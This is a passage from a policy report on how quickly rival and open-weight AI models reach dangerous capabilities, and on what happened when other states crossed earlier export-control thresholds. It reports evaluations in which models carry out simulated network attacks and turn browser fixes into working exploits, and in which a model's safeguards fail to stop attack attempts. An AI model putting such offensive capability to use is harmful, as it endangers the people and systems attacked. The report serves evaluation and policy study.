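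OpenAI's internal schedule for Astra from before 7 August would show how many of the 27 days before release were due to the threshold. Dated drafts of the Critical safeguards would show whether the company chose them before or after it knew which of them Astra could already meet. When OpenAI publishes its new framework, anyone can apply the new definitions to Astra. If Astra no longer belongs in the top level, and OpenAI has no new evidence that the model is less dangerous, the company will have raised the threshold.

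The useful documents from Anthropic are the forecasts it used in November. It could release them once they no longer help competitors, and readers could then compare them with the progress that followed. An even better test would be a model crossing a threshold when a competitor was about to release a similar one, and when no recent accident, government order or share sale could explain the company's behaviour. No crossing so far has met those conditions.

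## How soon other developers and states reach the same capability

Restrictions on a leading model prevent misuse only until somebody offers an equally capable model without them, so the case for them depends on how long that takes. By most measurements in 2026, it takes four to ten months. Northfield's vetting prevents 0.38 successful attacks on water utilities a year, so with a lag of six months it would prevent about 0.2 before Eastvale caught up.

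### Why leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the lag by the falling cost of training. Chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of almost four a year on average.

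This has two effects. More developers can afford any fixed level of ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and a small company can spend $1 million. The wait depends on how fast the cost falls:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall)

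Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million to train a model, and a small company can spend only $1 million. If the cost of training an equally capable model falls threefold a year, the small company waits about 4.2 years to match it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the wait is two years. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would make the wait about 2.6 years, before counting any improvement in chips. By the time the small company can match the original model, a leader that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

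The argument that a threshold becomes moot once others cross it rests on the access effect, in which more developers can reach a given capability over time. An attacker needs only a fixed level of ability, whether or not better models exist. But the performance effect, in which the leaders' own models also improve, means that the leaders usually reach the next dangerous capability first. When others reach capability X, a threshold for X may protect very little, while a threshold for a worse capability Y is just starting to matter.

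The leaders' advantage shrinks if an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending now improves them very little and latecomers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues also note that the leaders could use their better models to defend against weaker ones, but not in every field. For example, a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

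Their simple version assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone gets better methods at once. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the lag. The simple version also assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice they can also use other developers' models, which shortens the lag. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a plain-language summary by Heim and Pilz, calls the time before others catch up a "critical period", which is close to Toner's adaptation buffer.

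Running a model is also getting cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with an existing model had been falling about 13-fold a year. This doesn't show how soon another developer could train such a model, but it does let an attacker buy more attempts. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

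### What the lag estimates measure

Evaluators measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first matched its score. A short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

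Besides UK AISI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish regular estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. Its latest cyber figure is in Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. CAISI tests Chinese models for the US government. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

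| Source | What it measured | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 for cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones |
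| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data is public but 8 to 10 months where it is private. Models may have seen the public questions in training. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI, whose evaluation included private tests, found it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

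CAISI's scale also measures the difference in ability that those months can represent. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. The gap between the two models was small in mathematics but large in abstract reasoning and software engineering.

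It is unclear whether the lag is growing. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found a widening gap between American and Chinese models while the private firm Artificial Analysis found a steady one, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Rankings also change within weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because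 of export controls.

All these figures are measured from a leading model's release. Developers often have the model for months before that, so a rival's lag behind the best model in existence is longer. Abilities also take longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. That estimate covers benchmark scores, not the rare knowledge that weapons work requires.

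### Kimi K3 and the proposed cyber floor

An average lag is a poor guide to when others will reach a particular threshold, so it is better to take one proposed threshold and date each crossing. Anterola and colleagues, for example, propose a cyber floor of one complete run of the 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first to reach it, in April 2026, and neither was open-weight.

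Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a joint test, the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights. An ability that only two closed models had shown in April was therefore available to download about four months later. If the floor had been law in the United States alone, it could have kept this ability from attackers for only about that long.

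Kimi K3's result is the strongest recent example for the argument that thresholds stop mattering once others cross them, but it depends on a minimum that a model can meet with one lucky success. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. The best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified successes on its hardest set.

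Not everyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each, which would fill the memory of at least 18 H100 chips. A criminal group could rent that many chips, but it couldn't run the model on a laptop.

A model that lags by half a year can still be dangerous. Barry places Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, 6 to 7 months behind. In October Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the browser's code but had not yet reached users, so anyone who read them could work out which flaws remained in users' browsers. Defenders had at most days or weeks to respond, regardless of the lag between models.

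### Copying, theft and open release

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a rival's model. This saves it much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. According to The Korea Times, on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models in an "aggressive, malicious and targeted" way.

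Distillation may pass on everyday skills better than dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. This may be because a leading model refuses most requests for attack code, so few of the answers copied from it contain any. If so, a developer's misuse filters hinder its imitators as well as its customers, a benefit that the mootness argument leaves out. Nobody has shown how large this effect is. An easy test would be to train one copy of a model on answers from a filtered model and another on answers from the same model without filters.

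Anyone who stole a model's weights would get all of its abilities at once, including those the developer had blocked or not yet noticed. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model but would not have to pay to train it. The agencies' September accusation concerned copied answers, not stolen weights. Because a theft could eliminate a lag of many months overnight, security at the leading developer matters most while nobody else has the capability.

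Open release has the same effect for everyone, and it is lawful. CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out that one company can publish a model comparable to one that another company considers too dangerous to publish. Some developers now wait before releasing weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned at the time that open models with such cybersecurity skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two weeks is very short compared with a lag of six months, but Z.ai adopted this safeguard voluntarily.

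Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Other developers and states may also reach the same capability by using AI agents to rebuild private tools. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can re-create specialised biology models from limited published information. If they can, keeping such a model's weights private will stop others from getting an equivalent only until agents are good enough to build one.

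### Which states can build such models

The United States has the leading developers, and China is the only other state with models that these evaluations place within a year of theirs. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all released or previewed strong models in 2026, so China's position doesn't depend on one company. CAISI had noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. An agreement under which only one of these companies stopped publishing weights would therefore achieve little.

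At least five other states have developers or public programmes of their own, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a lag for any of them:

- **France** has Mistral, which CFG describes as strongly committed to open weights. In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters.
- **The United Arab Emirates** funded Falcon 180B, Hooker's example of a large model that a small one soon overtook, through a research institute in Abu Dhabi.
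- **Saudi Arabia** set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025.
- **South Korea** chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build national models.
- **India** subsidises computing power for local developers under a programme that the government approved in 2024.

Falcon's history shows that a large public budget is not enough to put a state near the frontier. The evidence of a current large model is strongest for France, but a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. For the other four, the public evidence of an intention to build leading models is clearer than the evidence of any success.

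Most other states rely on models from American or Chinese companies. But once a company publishes a model's weights, any state with enough chips can run and alter the model, so many more states can use a dangerous capability than can create one. The risk of misuse depends on the number of users, which can jump from a few to almost everyone in a day. Accidents during development depend instead on how many companies are building the models. So far, only a few companies in two countries build the most advanced ones, few enough for the negotiations that supporters of an agreement have in mind.

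### Whether dangerous abilities spread as fast as general scores

Estimates disagree on whether the lag behind the frontier is shorter for cyberattacks than for AI capabilities overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest the reverse, with a lag of six or seven months on cyber and four overall, though the two figures come from different months and models. The length of the task seems to matter more than the subject. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, but it had fewer long tests and could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the same results as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well.

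Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its new ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Six days later, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scores 142 on Epoch AI's general capability index, compared with 143 for Opus 4. If dangerous biological ability closely followed the general index, attackers would have had an equivalent model without those protections within a week.

Nobody has shown that other developers or states have reached the same capability. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a translation of an American think tank's report, says that R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the human experts. But the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices even from the best closed models.

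Open models seem close behind on scientific knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91 per cent of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, against 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. But on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. The ability to assist weapons work may spread faster than advanced hacking if it depends mostly on knowledge, but more slowly if it depends on guiding a beginner correctly for weeks, because open models lag most on long tasks.

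Open-weight models lag closed models by much more in safeguards than in capability. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous biology questions it was asked, while the most cautious closed model refused nearly all. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind in capability.

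Leading developers may also be extending their lead more slowly in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Capabilities could be reaching a ceiling, which would let other developers catch up, or the tests could be too easy to register further progress. If there is a ceiling, open models will soon be about as dangerous as closed ones. If the tests are too easy, the difference in how much open and closed models would help a novice may be much larger than the apparent four-month lag suggests.

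UK AISI warns against applying its estimate of the lag between closed and open models in cyber to other subjects, and it does not appear to have published an equivalent for biology. An evaluator could produce one by running the same private biology tests on every leading closed and open model, with refusals removed and the same budget for each, and recording when a closed model and an open model first reached each pass mark. To measure the lag in the ability that a weapons threshold describes, the tests should include long troubleshooting tasks as well as factual questions, and some novices in the next laboratory trial should work with the best open model instead of a closed one.

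OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September 2026 allows a test of whether the lag of four to seven months holds for advanced cyberattacks. Astra can defeat UK AISI's hardened network, and if the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same between January and April 2027. UK AISI has cautioned that its earlier figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps. A longer wait would suggest that thresholds for the most advanced attacks remain useful for longer than the average lag implies.

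## What became of earlier technology thresholds that other states crossed

Governments dealt with crossed thresholds long before AI. The best-documented case is the American limit on exports of powerful computers, which weapons designers use to simulate explosions and design aircraft. From the 1980s, companies needed the government's permission to sell computers above a certain speed to some countries. Ordinary computers kept reaching that speed, so the government raised the limit almost a thousandfold between 1994 and 2002.

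### The two bounds of a workable limit

Export controls on supercomputers were easy to enforce at first because the machines were large and few, and buyers needed prolonged help from the manufacturer (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). The main producers were the United States and Japan, which agreed in 1984 to control exports together. They began with a list of about ten named machines, which they replaced in 1991 with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (195 Mtops). The operations are "theoretical" because the rating comes from a formula applied to the hardware, not from timing a real program.

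In January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted export controls on personal computers such as IBM's PC-XT, because companies around the world were making millions of small computers and nobody could track where they went.

Ten years later, the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that a workable limit has to lie between two bounds:

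- The lower bound is the most powerful computer that a hostile state could get anyway, either by building it or by buying a model whose sales nobody can control.
- The upper bound is the computing power that the feared military uses require.

A limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without keeping machines from anyone, while a limit above the upper bound lets a hostile state buy a machine good enough for the weapons work. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, no limit can keep hostile states from using such machines for that work.

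In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Above it they found two groups of uses, one in weapons research that started at about 7,000 and one in military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have been workable. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, a limit could protect only the military operations group by 1997, and neither group by 2000.

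The upper bound for any one use also tends to fall, because better software does the same job with less computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops, about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced chips. A limit stays useful only if new military uses that need even more powerful machines keep appearing. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted the government to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

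### From 195 to 190,000

The table shows how the limit rose. From 1996 the figures are those for countries such as Russia and China.

| Year | Limit in Mtops | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The Clinton administration wanted 2,000, but Japan agreed only to 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Followed the 1995 study |
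| 1999 (announced) | 6,500 and 12,300 | Faster ordinary computers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Industry expected a 26,000-Mtops machine to be widely available in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton wanted to end the controls, but the law required them |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Industry expected new servers close to this level |

The 1995 study had concluded that trying to control computers below about 7,000 Mtops would soon be futile, and the government chose that figure as its limit for civilian buyers. Its limit for military buyers, 2,000 Mtops, was harder to justify, because the study had found that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 Mtops were already uncontrollable. Officials could not explain the choice of 2,000 to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

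GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that the number of computer export licences then fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Companies now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was particularly difficult in China. Seventeen American computers were illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move its IBM machines to a commercial computing centre.

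Inspectors could confirm where an exported computer was, but not what its owner used it for. China did not allow inspections until 1998. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, about 700 inspections were still outstanding in January 2002, some of them for computers that had become too slow to need a licence.

Computers were also much more useful to some weapons programmes than to others. A 1998 Energy Department study cited by GAO found that powerful computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on test explosions. Russia had less to gain because it already had extensive test data. A country building its first simple bomb would need only a personal computer. The limit therefore mattered most for countries that lacked computing power but had the other things they needed.

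In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) called US export controls on high-performance computers "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to name a use that was extremely important, that a hostile state could carry out, and that required computers the United States could still control.

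### What the auditors found

After the exports to Russia and China became known, Congress required the president to justify each increase. The president had to assess whether other countries could supply such computers, identify every significant military use of them, and assess how those uses would affect American security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2006.

#### Whether others had really caught up

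In 1998, GAO reported that the Stanford researchers had not backed up their claim that computers were uncontrollable. They had suggested, for example, that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

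But GAO and the researchers were partly answering different questions. Even if only American companies make a computer, the government may lose track of it once dealers resell thousands of used ones. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, said the researchers had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. This supports the researchers on the lower figure but does not show that computers at 7,000 Mtops were also beyond control. The bureau was also defending its own department's decision to loosen the limit.

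The increase to 190,000 Mtops is harder to defend. Industry representatives had told the government that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that, of the ten companies named in the president's justification, only Unisys was making such a server by May. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply, because industry had made its case informally. Countries of concern had struggled to build computers this powerful. The United States raised the limit before others had crossed it, and based the decision on a forecast from companies that wanted to sell more computers.

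#### What each increase allowed

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's August 2000 justification covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that computers of up to 28,000 Mtops could run, and did not explain how any of the 22 would affect American security. The president argued that most countries lacked the experience to use such computers for weapons, but the 1998 study he relied on had stated that it lacked the information to judge this.

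The Defense Department later replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly to list in full. That is a reasonable criticism of the law, but GAO found no sign in the president's 2006 report that the administration had asked Congress to change it. Without this analysis, nobody could tell whether the limit was still below the upper bound.

#### Linked computers

The limit applied to one machine at a time, but a buyer could link many ordinary machines into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the limit. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, though running a cluster was harder than assembling it.

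Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful computer. The comparison depends on the task, because a cluster works well when its processors can each do a separate part of a calculation, but less well when they must constantly exchange results.

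#### A new unit

In 2006 the government replaced Mtops with a measure that better distinguished specialised supercomputers from clusters of ordinary chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula could overstate the scientific power of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it does not.

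The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion operations a second. Ordinary clusters were given a weight of 0.3, so they could reach 2.5 teraflops without a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83. The bureau said this level took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, the United States stopped restricting computers that China could already build but kept restricting specialised machines.

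This was a better measure, but the choice of 0.75 was still hard to check. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not find out why officials had preferred it to other levels. The officials had relied partly on a public ranking based on self-reported figures, though Commerce said the government had compared those figures with its own tests. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need no licence under the new limit.

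The limit has lasted because regulators kept raising it. One later version stood at 29 weighted teraflops, almost forty times the 2006 figure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) has since revised the rules for computers again. But the controls at best preserved part of the American lead, and they never kept any fixed level of computing power from other states for long. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least thirty times the 1991 limit.

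### Encryption

American limits on encryption collapsed much faster. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition because it wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992 it gave quick approval to exports of certain products only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

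In Goodman and colleagues' terms, the lower bound was already too high. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and programmers in any country could turn it into software. PGP, a free American encryption program released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet. The limit could make strong encryption less convenient for foreigners, but it could not stop a determined user from getting it.

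Meanwhile, the permitted keys became too weak to protect ordinary customers. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with spare computing time. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government raised the limit to 56 bits, then in January 2000 allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

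The old limit continued to cause harm after it lapsed. Some software kept the weak "export-grade" option, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick certain browsers and websites into using it. A threshold that forces companies to weaken a protective technology can therefore leave the public less safe for years.

### Missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime has kept its original threshold, but drones now exceed it. Seven industrial democracies created the regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its 35 current members apply a presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. That payload was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The regime is not a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

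The Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold helped to restrain some missile programmes. Argentina, for example, abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. But North Korea and Iran, which are not members of the regime, built missiles far beyond the threshold.

The threshold suited large drones less well. The American Reaper exceeds it, although it flies like a slow aircraft and militaries use it mainly for surveillance and small strikes. The United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, and China, which is outside the regime, sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Israel, another non-member, also became a major drone exporter. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the presumption of denial to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and in 2025 it began reviewing exports of large drones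 much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft.

American officials had concluded that refusing to sell these drones did little good if the buyer could go to China. This mootness argument was fairly strong for the drones but much weaker for long-range ballistic missiles, which fewer countries could supply, and the United States kept the stricter rule for those missiles.

Other dangerous drones were always below the threshold. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine, carries only about 50 kilograms. The regime has looser controls for drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load, but these do not bind Iran. The threshold was based on the weight of a nuclear warhead, so it was a poor measure of the harm that thousands of cheap drones could do.

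### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of a threshold that stayed in place after other states crossed it. In force since 1970, it recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a condition that five countries meet. Because the date is fixed, the threshold does not change when another state builds a bomb.

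Four states besides the five recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have crossed the nuclear weapons threshold. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons, and Israel is widely thought to have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. After India tested a device in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules, though in 2008 the group exempted India from one of its central rules.

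In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so a state can give up a capability after crossing the threshold. The treaty gave governments a common rule and gave inspectors access to civilian nuclear sites, but it was only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Many relied on American protection or decided that a bomb would do them more harm than good.

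The nuclear threshold also kept its purpose because each new nuclear state adds another chance of war, theft or accident, even though nine states already have arsenals. By contrast, people trying to avoid eavesdropping gain almost nothing from an eleventh supplier of strong encryption if they already have ten to choose from.

### Why some thresholds held

The table compares the four cases.

| Technology | What a newcomer needs | Who can supply it | How easily it spreads | What happened to the threshold |
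|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Fast processors and ways to link them | At first mainly two countries, later many sellers of ordinary parts | Quickly, as ordinary chips improve | It rose repeatedly |
| Encryption | Published mathematics and programming skill | Programmers almost anywhere | Almost instantly, by copying software | It lapsed |
| Missiles and large drones | Engines, guidance systems and airframes | Few countries for long-range missiles, many more for drones | Slowly for missiles, faster for drones | It stayed for missiles, but the United States relaxed it for drones |
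| Nuclear weapons | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Few states | Slowly, since each bomb needs its own material | It held, with exceptions |

Control of a scarce material seems to have mattered most. Someone who copies a bomb design still needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either normally takes a large industrial plant. Encryption had no such obstacle, and supercomputers lost theirs once buyers could assemble a powerful machine from ordinary parts.

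Shared interest mattered too. Although the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, both wanted few nuclear states and supported the treaty. Computer and drone exporters, by contrast, had a reason to loosen the rules, because a sale they refused could go to a competitor. According to Johnston, American computer companies repeatedly pressed for higher limits, citing the business they might lose to foreign rivals.

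Four cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Nuclear controls benefited from both a scarce material and a strong shared interest, so we cannot tell whether either would have been enough alone. The missile case suggests that difficult engineering can slow a technology's spread even when some capable states stay outside an agreement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The two-bound test carries over to AI fairly well. For preventing misuse, the lower bound is the most capable model that anyone can download, and the upper bound is the ability an attacker needs. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has raised the lower bound to the cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed, so restricting other models that only just reach that floor now keeps little capability from attackers. Restricting a model that can defeat a hardened network may still keep a lot from them, at least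 until an open-weight model can do the same.

Nobody knows where the upper bound is for biological weapons. Goodman and colleagues could ask American weapons designers what computers they needed, but AI developers have no comparable group to ask how capable a model must be before a novice can succeed with its help. The laboratory trials have not settled that question.

AI also combines features of the four technologies. Training a leading model takes scarce hardware from a few suppliers, as early supercomputing did, which is why the United States has restricted advanced chips and supercomputing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated those rules. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, the model spreads like encryption software, and unlike nuclear weapons, because almost anyone can download a copy.

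The United States could accept better computers in China if its own were better still, because it wanted a military advantage over other states. A lead does not help in the same way against a terrorist with a biological weapon. Raising an AI threshold as others catch up might be sensible if the restriction no longer prevents anything, but the danger would remain.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated faster than the supercomputer limit did. The government raised that limit by an average factor of about 2.4 a year between 1994 and 2002, mainly because ordinary machines were improving. With AI, the computation needed to reach a given ability also falls, by an estimated factor of six a year. Faster hardware raises the lowest workable limit while better training methods reduce the highest, so the range in which a limit can work may close.

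Crossing an AI threshold is also harder to detect than crossing a nuclear one. Seismic instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, and inspectors can take samples at an enrichment plant. But a company can train a dangerous model in an ordinary-looking data centre, and may not know what the model can do until someone tests it.

AI capability thresholds differ from earlier technology thresholds most in what they require. Export limits on computers, encryption and missiles were meant to keep a technology from others, so they lost most of their purpose once those others could get it elsewhere. An AI capability threshold can also require a developer to secure its own model, monitor it and test whether it stays under control. A closer precedent for those duties is the way nuclear states guard their own weapons, which the United States kept doing after the Soviet Union built a bomb.
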